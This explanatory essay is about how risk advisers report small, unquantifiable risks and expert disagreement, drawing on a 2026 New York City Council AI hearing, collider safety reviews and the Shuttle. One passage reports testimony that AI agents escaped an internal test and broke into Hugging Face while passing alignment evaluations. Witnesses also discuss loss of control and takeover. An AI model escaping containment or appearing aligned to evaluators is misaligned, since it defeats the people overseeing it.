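# How advisers report small, unquantifiable risks and expert disagreement to decision-makers

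## The problem: a decision is due, the risk has no number and the experts disagree

An expert adviser on risk assesses how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. The decision-maker, such as a legislator, regulator, company board or executive, chooses what to do about it. For familiar dangers such as house fires and car crashes, the adviser can use records of past cases to put a number on the risk. When a danger is new, rare and very large, there are no such records and the experts disagree, but the decision-maker may still be unable to wait.

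### The New York City Council hearing

The New York City Council faced this problem on 5 October 2026, at a hearing on ten bills to regulate artificial intelligence in the city. All 51 members sat as one committee for the first time since 2022 (Stan, 2026, *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*). One proposal would let people sue AI developers for harm in certain circumstances and would require third parties to validate some systems before they are deployed in the city. Another would give whistleblowers a share of the fines resulting from their reports (The Business Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*).

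Julie Menin, speaker of the New York City Council, asked representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario". None gave a figure. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, said she did not know, and that it did not matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "None of these levels is remotely acceptable." Menin called this "flippant at best" (Associated Press, in KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*, 2026). She concluded that no company on the panel "can quantify the risk of something cataclysmic happening" (Ya Libnan, *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own*, 2026).

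Former employees of the same laboratories gave estimates more readily. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, told the Council that on the current path humanity was "more likely than not" to lose control of AI, and that this could end in extinction. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, puts the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three", according to *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026). Surveys of AI researchers collect similar figures.

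The witnesses were answering different questions, so their answers don't belong on a single scale running from no answer through a third to more than a half. When Dwyer said "I don't know", she was describing her own knowledge. Coxon and Turner gave personal probabilities, which express how strongly one person expects an event. When Dwyer said that no such level was acceptable, she was making a claim about what people should put up with. Somebody could hold that view whether the true chance was 20% or one in a billion.

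Even the two personal probabilities do not obviously conflict. Coxon's is for loss of control and Turner's is for a takeover, and the press accounts give no date for either. Coxon said only that loss of control *could* end in extinction, so his probability of extinction may be well under a half. At the hearing Turner also spoke of a "reasonably high chance", and people can mean very different odds by a phrase like that. *Communicating Uncertainty*, by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how American intelligence analysts agreed to call a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 a "serious possibility". When their colleague Sherman Kent asked what odds they had had in mind, the answers ran from 1:4 to 4:1.

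### Risk, uncertainty and confidence

The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), used "risk" for chances that people can measure and "uncertainty" for those they cannot. One of his examples of a measurable chance was the bursting of champagne bottles. Nobody can predict which bottles will burst in the cellar, but a nearly constant share of them do, so the producer can treat the breakage as an ordinary cost. The producer cannot measure the chance that people will still want champagne in thirty years, because there is no set of similar cases to count. In everyday speech, people call both kinds of chance "risk". An *unquantifiable risk*, in that looser sense, is one for which no data or tested model supports a single probability. An adviser may still be able to put bounds on it or say that it is larger than some other risk.

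Anyone can put a number on an uncertainty in Knight's sense. For example, the New York City Comptroller's *AI and New York City's Fiscal Future* describes AI's path as impossible to predict with precision, then assigns a percentage to each of five economic scenarios. This is consistent with the subjectivist view of probability, on which a person's probability for an event is whatever their choices among gambles reveal, and a person can gamble on anything. How much the number is worth to somebody else depends on what it is based on.

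*Confidence*, in the technical sense, means how well the evidence and the agreement among experts support a probability. (In ordinary speech, "I'm 70% confident" just states the probability.) Suppose a weather service announces a 70% chance of rain, and a neighbour glances at the clouds and also says 70%. The probability is the same, but the service has a long forecasting record and the neighbour doesn't. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that rain follows the service's 70% forecasts about 70% of the time. Experts don't always do better than the neighbour, though. Philip Tetlock spent years collecting probability judgments from foreign policy specialists and found them generally overconfident, as Fischhoff recounts in the same essay.

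Some of the testimony in New York was more about how far to trust risk estimates than about how likely harm is. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the Council that developers are poor at noticing misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend. His example was the group of agents that escaped an internal OpenAI test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Gioino, Kokotajlo said those agents had "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations". If he is right, an estimate of low risk that rests on such evaluations deserves less confidence, though it may still be correct.

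When the evidence does not single out one probability, an adviser can give a range, which theorists call an *imprecise probability*. A mechanic who looks over an old car, for example, may say only that the chance of a breakdown within a year is between 10% and 30%. The range is honest, but it makes the buyer's choice harder than a single figure would, and people tend to dislike that. Daniel Ellsberg showed how strong this dislike can be in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), with a thought experiment about an urn.

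The urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion that nobody knows. Somebody draws one ball at random. The player chooses between bets I and II, and then, separately, between bets III and IV:

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 | 0 to 2/3 |
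| III | $100 | $0 | $100 | 1/3 to 1 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

Most people prefer I to II and IV to III. No single probability *b* for black can explain both choices. A player who wants the better chance of $100 and prefers I to II must think that *b* is less than 1/3. Bet III wins unless the ball is black, so its chance is 1 − *b*. If the player prefers IV, which has a 2/3 chance, then 1 − *b* must be less than 2/3, which makes *b* greater than 1/3. Both choices favor the bet with known odds, a preference economists call *ambiguity aversion*. Ellsberg thought that a reasonable person could stand by both choices after seeing the contradiction, while defenders of the standard theory still regard them as an error to correct. An adviser who says "about a third" may therefore lead a listener to a different decision than one who says "somewhere between zero and two thirds", even though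 the middle of that range is a third.

### Total and added risk

A house by a river has a 1% chance of flooding each year. A developer paves a field upstream, more water runs off, and the total risk rises to 1.2% a year. The *added risk* of an action is the probability of harm if somebody takes it minus the probability if nobody does, so the paving adds 0.2 percentage points. Papers on AI policy usually call added risk "marginal risk".

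Menin asked about the total risk, but the Council was choosing among bills and needed to know how much difference each one would make. Someone who shares Coxon's view that loss of control is more likely than not may still think that a city's whistleblower law would barely change the odds, while someone who puts the total risk at 1% may think that a particular rule would halve it. Coxon gave the Council a more useful kind of answer about a proposed "kill switch" for rogue AI systems. He thought it might help in the short term but would probably not be enough in the long run, The Business Times reported. A legislator can use that rough judgment of the switch's effect without first agreeing with him about extinction.

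### Four sources of disagreement

Council members who heard these witnesses might reasonably have asked for more research before voting, but whether it would help depends on why the experts disagree. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines this question using arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview programme. A group of language models broke each guest's reasoning into premises and labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal belief, a definition or an evaluation. For an adviser, forecasts belong with causal beliefs because nobody can collect data about the future, and that leaves four sources of disagreement.

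Experts may disagree because they have *different evidence*. For example, two plumbers may disagree about a leak because only one has looked behind the wall. In AI, a developer's staff may have seen test results that outsiders have not. Sharing existing data or collecting more can settle this kind of dispute.

Experts may have *different causal models* and so draw different conclusions from the same facts. Koçak and colleagues compare Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks people can manage the catastrophic risks of AI, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of a superintelligent system is impossible. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree on what current systems can do. LeCun expects countermeasures to keep pace with each new danger, as they have with earlier technologies, while Yampolskiy argues that an extinction risk allows no second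 chance. Data can settle a dispute like this only if the two models predict different things that somebody can observe in time. Observers could check how fast AI capabilities grow, but they could not safely test whether humanity would recover from losing control.

*Different definitions of the harm* are a third source of disagreement. "Loss of control", "takeover" and "catastrophe" overlap but are not the same event, so two people who agree about everything else will give different probabilities if each is estimating a different one. More data won't resolve this. The experts have to agree on wording or translate their estimates into each other's terms.

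Finally, experts may have *different values*. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes AI companions, and the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman do not dispute the measured fall in loneliness among users. But Huberman doubts whether relief from an artificial partner is the good that anyone wanted. Another loneliness study would not settle that question. People settle such differences by bargaining or voting, if at all.

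Koçak and colleagues found that disputes about existential risk are mainly about causes and forecasts, and rarely about current facts. This offers only modest hope to a legislator who wants to wait for the science. They mention an earlier project in which opposing experts spent months in structured discussion and still converged very little. The finding calls for some caution because podcast guests are not a sample of advisers, and language models sorted the arguments, although two human coders checked the results for thirty speakers. Another result may matter more in a committee room. Speakers left about 42% of their evaluative premises and 40% of their definitions unstated, compared with 9% of their factual premises. Listeners therefore hear an argument about facts and can easily miss the values and definitions it depends on.

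### Who advises and who decides

These distinctions lead to the conventional division of labour. The adviser reports how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, how much confidence the estimate deserves and where the experts disagree. The decision-maker weighs the harm against the benefits and other uses of the money, and answers to voters or shareholders for the result. Fischhoff writes in Issues in Science and Technology that experts have a duty to tell decision-makers candidly what they do and do not know. Decision-makers have a duty to demand that candour and protect the experts who provide it, because an adviser who expects punishment for admitting doubt will learn to bluster or waffle.

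Dwyer had good precedent for refusing to name a figure. In a 2007 estimate on Iraq, American intelligence agencies explained that precise numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". Fischhoff understands this worry but still thinks advisers should give a number, because decision-makers who don't get one have to guess it and may guess badly. In October 2005 he and his colleagues asked two groups how likely H5N1 bird flu was to begin spreading efficiently between people within three years. Most of the public health experts put the chance at around 10%. A group of technology experts, who were well informed but worked outside the field, gave higher figures. Fischhoff thinks they had most likely noticed how worried the health experts were and assumed that the probability must be high. A 10% chance was enough to worry about, given that the respondents expected the virus to kill 15%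 of those who caught it.

The other half of Dwyer's answer concerns the decision-maker, and it contains a sound idea. If every plausible value of a probability leads to the same choice, nobody needs to know the exact value, and decision analysts have worked out several rules for choosing without an agreed number. But this does not remove the need for a number. If a 1% chance of catastrophe is unacceptable, a company that goes on training models must either believe its own chance is lower or be doing something it considers unacceptable. Dwyer proposes that OpenAI should not train a model without an extremely strong case that people can keep it under control. This test raises the same question, because someone has to decide how strong the case must be, and that would be OpenAI, which also assesses the risk, decides whether to take it and profits if all goes well.

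Menin also asked the companies about a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the sake of the technology's benefits. Dwyer replied that some risks are clearly unacceptable, but that it was important to get the technology to as many people as possible, Dugan reported in the *Wall Street Journal*. Both men were describing a trade-off, and neither remark includes a probability. Experts in machine learning have no special authority to decide how much danger the public should accept in return for a benefit.

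"Negligible" is more misleading than "acceptable" because it sounds like a measurement rather than a value judgment. A surgeon who tells a patient that an operation carries a negligible risk to the voice may mean 1%. An accountant might well agree that this is negligible, but a professional singer would want to hear the figure. The surgeon knows the 1% better than either patient does, but can't tell from medicine alone whether it is small enough to neglect. The word does no harm where the decision-maker has already defined it, say in a regulation that sets a negligible risk at less than one death per million people exposed. The adviser then only has to report whether the estimate falls below that limit, and how sure anyone can be of that.

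## How far a very small risk estimate can be trusted

Suppose a regulation defines a negligible risk as less than one death per million people exposed, and a company asks for approval of a new drug. The adviser then needs enough evidence to distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in ten thousand. The simplest method is to count deaths, but this requires observing a far larger group than most people expect.

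### What a clean record proves

The company gives the drug to 3,000 patients and it kills none of them. Call the unknown chance of a death *p*, and assume it is the same for every patient and that one patient's fate doesn't affect another's. The chance that *n* patients all survive is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians by convention look for the largest *p* that would still leave a 5% chance of a record this clean:

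(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The *rule of three* gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 1 in 1,000 on the risk of death when none of 3,000 patients dies. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take three million patients with no deaths, or about 4.7 million with one death.

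An upper bound is different from an estimate. The company's clean record would occur every time with a harmless drug, and more often than not with a drug that kills one patient in 5,000. The rule also assumes that the trials resemble the situation the adviser cares about. If an AI developer ran three million test conversations with a model and saw no harm, the bound would still not cover users who ask for things the testers never tried.

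### A trial of added risk

An added risk is the difference between two probabilities, so measuring it directly requires two groups. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) used this design to study whether language models might help untrained people make biological weapons. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a working laboratory to attempt, without instruction, five tasks that together model the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence. A randomly chosen half could use the internet but no AI. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen requests.

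The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, so the result doesn't show that AI is no help. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

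The interval is wide because almost everyone failed. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both no effect (a ratio of 1) and a doubling lie well inside that interval. They conclude that the average effect is probably modest and that the data probably rule out anything above 2.6 times. This is a fair summary of the trial. Other results also suggest some benefit, since participants with AI did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. But a legislator who hears "no significant difference" should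 know that the same data are consistent with AI more than doubling the number of successes.

The ratio gives the added risk only when combined with a baseline risk. If the danger rises in proportion to success in the laboratory, the added risk is the baseline multiplied by one less than the ratio. A ratio of 1.42 therefore adds 0.42 in a million a year to a baseline of one in a million, and a thousand times as much to a baseline of one in a thousand. The trial could not measure the baseline, which depends on how many people want to attempt an attack and can get the materials.

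The result also reflects the AI models available during the trial, from June to August 2025, with GPT-5 available only for the last two weeks. Participants had four hours of training in how to use the models, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Developers have released much more capable models since, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst-case estimate. A developer deciding whether to release a model in late 2026 can learn from the trial how to measure this kind of help, but not how much help its own model would give.

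### When the argument itself may be wrong

Nobody can run a trial of a catastrophe, so an adviser who gives a tiny probability for one is usually relying on an argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that when an expert calculates a one in a billion chance of disaster, the figure rests on the unstated assumption that the calculation is right.

Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound. P(X|A) means the probability of X given A. The argument is either sound or unsound, and the disaster could happen in either case, so the total probability is the sum of two parts:

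P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

For example, an engineer calculates that a dam has a one in a billion chance of bursting this year. An adviser thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of a burst is 1 in 10,000. The chance that the calculation is flawed and the dam bursts is then 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in 10 million. The chance that the calculation is sound and the dam bursts is almost exactly one in a billion, so the total is about one in 10 million, a hundred times the engineer's figure.

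Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the engineer is wrong. If she refines her work and gets one in a trillion, the total hardly moves, but a colleague who checks her work and halves the chance of a flaw would almost halve the total. The chance of a flaw matters this much only when the estimate is very small. If the engineer had said 10%, the same doubts would have barely changed the total.

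According to Ord and colleagues, an argument can fail in three places. The background theory may be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it. The theory may be adequate but the model may leave something out. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium. Or someone may make a mistake in the calculation. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

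It is hard to say how often scientific papers contain serious flaws. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical papers which estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper got the scrutiny that those in top journals do. They treat this as a minimum for serious flaws, because many flawed papers are never retracted. The estimate is a rough guide at best, since physics may have a different error rate from medicine and some retractions are due to fraud.

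The obvious objection is that the two new inputs are guesses. The adviser in the example has no data on flawed dam calculations, and still less on how dams behave when the calculations about them are wrong. This table gives the approximate total for a stated risk of one in a billion under different guesses:

| Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed: 1 in 1,000 | Risk if flawed: 1 in 10,000 | Risk if flawed: 1 in a million |
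|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 91 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 91 million | 1 in 910 million |

The totals differ by a factor of about nine thousand, so I would be wrong to call any one of them *the* risk.

The formula is still useful for testing the original figure. One in a billion is roughly right only if the chance of a flaw multiplied by the risk given a flaw is below one in a billion. An expert who quotes that figure but admits a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw has to explain why the dam's risk of failure would be below one in a million even if the analysis were flawed.

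*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with those before the Challenger disaster, answers the objection differently, arguing that when a choice is unavoidable, rough and contested expert probabilities are all anyone has. That is true, but rough probabilities do harm if people mistake them for calculations. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the first atomic bomb test if the chance of it destroying the world had been above three in a million, and that the calculation came out slightly lower. The technical analysis contains no such number, and Hans Bethe, who worked on the problem, thought Compton had made it up.

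Doubt about an estimate of one in a billion tends to raise it, because the figure is so close to zero that nearly any alternative is higher. This answers a second objection, that doubt should be able to lower an estimate as well as raise it, as it can with a middling estimate.

### The collider reviews

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it might create a *strangelet*, a hypothetical lump of matter containing particles called strange quarks. A negatively charged strangelet could attract ordinary nuclei, absorb them and grow until it had consumed the Earth.

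Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, used cosmic rays to estimate the risk. Cosmic rays have struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it, but a strangelet made that way would be moving very fast and would probably break up, whereas one made by two beams meeting head-on could be nearly at rest. They therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would end up inside new stars and destroy them, and astronomers would see extra supernovae. From the observed number of supernovae, Dar and colleagues derived an upper bound on the risk of about two in a billion per year of running, and concluded that "it is safe to run RHIC for 500 million years".

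In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) showed that this conclusion does not follow. If the true risk were equal to the bound, running the experiment for 500 million years would more likely than not destroy the Earth. Over the planned ten years, the bound was two in 100 million, and multiplying it by a population of six billion gives 120 expected deaths. Kent doubted that any government would have approved a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. De Rújula called the multiplication "absurd". Kent's test for a bound is whether people would go ahead if they knew the risk was exactly that high. If they wouldn't, the bound alone can't reassure them.

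Brookhaven's panel had used the survival of the Moon to bound the risk. Kent reports that the first version of its review said that bounds as weak as 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". The panel removed such remarks after his criticism. The revised bounds ran from 1 in 50 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on what the panel assumed about how strangelets behave. Kent added in a 2015 note that these figures are based on one expected disaster over the Moon's lifetime, which would still leave the Moon a 37% chance of surviving. Using the usual 95% confidence level means basing them on three expected disasters (the "rule of three"), which makes each bound three times weaker.

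The panel mainly replied that its case had never depended on the Moon. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues argue in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that a disaster needs four things at once: strange matter must be stable in bulk, small lumps of it must last long enough, the collider must be able to make them, and they must be negatively charged. Theory counts against each one. They add that no limit can be set on the risk if critics may assume arbitrarily bad physics. Kent accepted that the risk is zero if current theory is right. In terms of the formula, the panel was describing P(X|A), while Kent was asking what risk remained if A was false.

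After RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in the safety argument. People can only ever observe a planet that has survived, so Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Ord and colleagues rightly treat this as proof that expert reviews can contain errors that the experts miss. But when Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for the effect, they arrived at a bound below one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the earlier one. A flawed argument can still have a correct conclusion, so the second guess in the formula matters as much as the first.

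The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, raised the same question about microscopic black holes. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that cosmic rays had already carried out the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on Earth. If each counts as a trial, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 100,000 on the risk from one programme, which is not reassuring when the whole planet is at risk. Counting all the stars in the visible universe raises the number of programmes to 10³¹ and lowers the bound to 3 in 10³¹. Speed again weakens the comparison, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray might move fast enough to pass straight through the Earth.

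Ellis and colleagues therefore gave three arguments, each covering a way the previous one could fail. Physicists expect tiny black holes to evaporate at once. If they did not, most would carry an electric charge, and the Earth and Sun would have stopped billions of them without any visible harm. If the black holes were both stable and neutral, very dense stars would still stop them, and any that could grow fast enough to threaten the Earth would have destroyed those stars long ago. Ord and colleagues praise this design. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The arguments here share some physics, so combining them reduces the chance of error by less than that.

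Ellis and colleagues concluded that there was "no basis for any conceivable threat" and gave no probability. One of them, Michelangelo Mangano, mentioned a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). No human argument can support a total risk that low, because the argument itself may be flawed. Even if the chance of a flaw running through every layer of the argument were one in a million, and the risk in that case were one in a million, the total would be 10⁻¹², which is 10²⁸ times 10⁻⁴⁰.

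Ord and colleagues thought that the LHC review should not be the final word. They supposed, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that the review had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The risk of disaster if the review was flawed would then have to be below 0.15%, and they thought it too bold to assume this without further argument. They seem to ask too much here, because even if the review was flawed, a disaster would require that dangerous black holes be physically possible and yet have left no visible sign in the stars. Many physicists would put the probability of that well below 0.15%. But they would be making a judgment about an unknown failure, and the review did not include one for outsiders to examine.

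### The Space Shuttle

The LHC has since run for years without destroying anything, as both sides expected. The Space Shuttle provides a better test, because NASA lost two. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the first loss, in January 1986, when Challenger broke apart and its crew of seven died. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the commission's report, describes estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew that ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the lower ones from managers. Feynman noted that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

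Before Challenger's last flight, the Shuttle had flown 24 times without the loss of a vehicle. By the rule of three, the upper 95% confidence limit on the risk was therefore about 1 in 8 per flight. That record was compatible with both the engineers' estimate of about 1 in 100 and the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss to establish the managers' figure from the flight record alone.

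But during the flights, hot gas had repeatedly eroded the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster rockets' joints, without burning all the way through. Managers took this as a sign that the seals could stand some damage. Feynman compared this reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot "is little comfort for the next", as Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report* recounts. Ord and colleagues recommend checking an estimate for a rare disaster against the smaller, more common failures it also predicts. The designers had not expected the seals to erode at all, so each eroded seal was a reason to doubt the argument behind the low figure, even though every crew had come home.

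NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, before the programme ended in 2011. The chance of losing at least two would have been about 39% if the engineers' figure had been right for every flight, and about one in a million if the managers' figure had been. Two losses are too few to estimate the risk precisely, and they are consistent with any average from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 19. The risk also changed over time. According to collectSPACE, a later NASA study found that the Shuttle had become ten times safer since its first flight, and the programme's manager, John Shannon, said that there had been "no way to know at the time" what the real risk was. Nobody could have known it exactly, but the engineers' estimate was of the right order of magnitude, and they made it before the second loss.

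An adviser who heard both groups in 1985 could have combined their estimates without deciding which was right. If she gave the managers' case a 90% chance of being sound and accepted the engineers' 1 in 100 if it was not, the formula would give a total risk of about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the managers' figure. The total would still be about 1 in 1,000 if the managers had claimed one in a billion.

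## Putting a small added risk into words and numbers

The way an adviser words a figure such as 1 in 1,000 can change the decision. Suppose a port wants to let tankers of liquefied gas dock near a town, and the town council asks how dangerous that would be. The adviser is 90% certain that the tankers would add between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000 to the annual chance of a catastrophic fire. Her median estimate is about 1 in 30,000, meaning she thinks the true figure is equally likely to be higher or lower than that.

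### The forms open to an adviser

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) publishes more than 500 scientific assessments and reports a year, so it has had to standardise how it expresses uncertainty. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019) lists eight types of expression that EFSA's experts may use. The examples here are shortened from *for Communicators*, EFSA's checklist for the guidance.

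| Expression | Example | EFSA's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified conclusion | Contaminated feed is a "low health risk" for sheep | Keep the experts' wording, and make available how certain they must be to use it |
| Source of uncertainty | There are few data on how much of a toxin animals eat | Name the sources that matter most, and explain that the conclusion allows for them |
| Size or direction of uncertainty, in words or symbols | "Very high uncertainty" about exposure | Define the words or symbols numerically |
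| Inconclusive assessment | Experts could not reach a conclusion for rabbits | Give the reason, and don't hint at an answer |
| Precise probability | 50% certain that between 10,000 and 200,000 greenhouse tulips are infested | State exactly what the percentage refers to |
| Approximate probability | 66–90% certain (likely) that an ageing population has contributed to a rise in listeria cases | Give both ends of the range, with the number before the word |
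| Probability distribution | About 16 in 100 slaughtered dairy cows were pregnant; 98% certain that the average was between 2 and 60 | Give non-specialists a central estimate and a range instead of a curve |
| Two-dimensional distribution, which separates variation between cases from doubt about the figures | Toddlers exceed the safe intake of a pesticide on 10 days in 10,000; 95% certain that it is between 1 and 40 | Give selected results, and keep the variation and the doubt apart |

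The vaguest thing the port's adviser could tell the council is that a catastrophic fire "cannot be ruled out". That is true whether the tankers add a risk of one in a billion or one in ten, and it is also true of a town with no port. The closest option in EFSA's list is the inconclusive assessment, which experts may use when, as far as they know, the probability could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The adviser knows much more than that. In *for Assessors*, EFSA asks experts who are not totally uncertain to set out what the science does support and to quantify their doubt, unless the law or the decision-maker requires a plain yes or no.

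She could also call the fire "very unlikely". This gives the council a rough ranking, but each member will attach a different number to the phrase.

The adviser could instead compare the added risk with a known one, for example by writing that the tankers are about as dangerous as the fuel depot the town already has. This is fair only if both figures cover the same period and the same kind of harm. Comparing the fire with one resident's chance of dying in a car crash would treat an event that could kill hundreds of people at once like the death of one person. Comparisons can also influence people more than the adviser intends. Hart and colleagues describe a study of cancer risk in which people thought their own risk was higher when they also learned how it compared with the average. And the council has not agreed to a second hazard of the same size just because it has put up with one depot.

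An upper bound, such as "less than 1 in 1,000 a year", is informative. But in experiments by Hohle and Teigen, which Hart and colleagues review, most people who heard only a bound guessed a probability close to it, even when the bound allowed a very wide range. Council members who did the same here would be thinking of a risk more than thirty times the adviser's median. "Less than" also drew people's attention to reasons why the event might not happen, while "more than" drew it to reasons why it might. EFSA suggests giving the probability for a second value as well. The adviser could write that she is 95% certain the added risk is below 1 in 1,000 and 50% certain it is below 1 in 30,000.

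She could instead give the whole range. EFSA's experts must attach a probability to any range they give, because otherwise readers can't tell whether its ends are the worst imaginable values or just unusual ones. Readers also interpret ranges differently. In one study of environmental risks, 22% of participants focused on the highest value. In another, around one in ten thought that values near the ends were more likely than those in the middle, and giving a central estimate made this mistake less common.

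Hart and colleagues advise against calling the central estimate the "best" one. This caution is justified for very small risks, because the median and the mean can differ greatly. If the adviser's uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, her median is 1 in 30,000 but her mean is about 1 in 3,500. The mean is more than eight times higher because values near 1 in 1,000, though improbable, are much larger than the rest. A council that wants to multiply the probability of a fire by the number of deaths needs the mean. The full distribution contains both figures, but few council members could read them off a graph. When researchers showed people probability curves and asked for the mean, participants tended to point to the peak.

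All of these numbers depend on what the adviser has included. Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018), in *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, prefer numbers because words are ambiguous and tend to imply value judgments, and because many decisions require comparing quantities. They also require experts to report, alongside the number, any uncertainty they could not include in it. If the port's adviser cannot estimate the risk of sabotage, she should write that her range assumes there will be none. Otherwise the council will assume that the 1 in 1,000 limit covers sabotage, which she never assessed.

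### Calibrated scales

Some organisations try to make verbal likelihoods exact by assigning each one a probability range. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, uses the scale set out in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). American intelligence agencies follow Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). EFSA adapted its scale from the IPCC's.

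| Term | IPCC | US intelligence | EFSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain (IPCC), almost certain (US, EFSA) | 99–100% | 95–99% | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% | 90–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% | 66–90% |
| About as likely as not (IPCC, EFSA), roughly even chance (US) | 33–66% | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% | 10–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% | 5–10% |
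| Exceptionally unlikely (IPCC), almost no chance (US), almost impossible (EFSA) | 0–1% | 1–5% | 0–1% |

(The IPCC and EFSA also have an "extremely likely" and an "extremely unlikely", for the top and bottom 5% or so.)

Both of the older scales appear to be current. *Confident, likely, or both?* (2020) notes that the IPCC had not updated its framework since 2010. In April 2026 the panel's authors were still working on the first draft of their next physical science report, according to the IPCC's *Second Lead Author Meeting of the Working Group I contribution* (2026). Later amendments to Directive 203 deal with training and the office that handles analysts' complaints.

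The same words have different meanings in different columns. A 15% chance is "very unlikely" to an American intelligence analyst but only "unlikely" to a climate scientist. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so anything "very unlikely" is also "unlikely".

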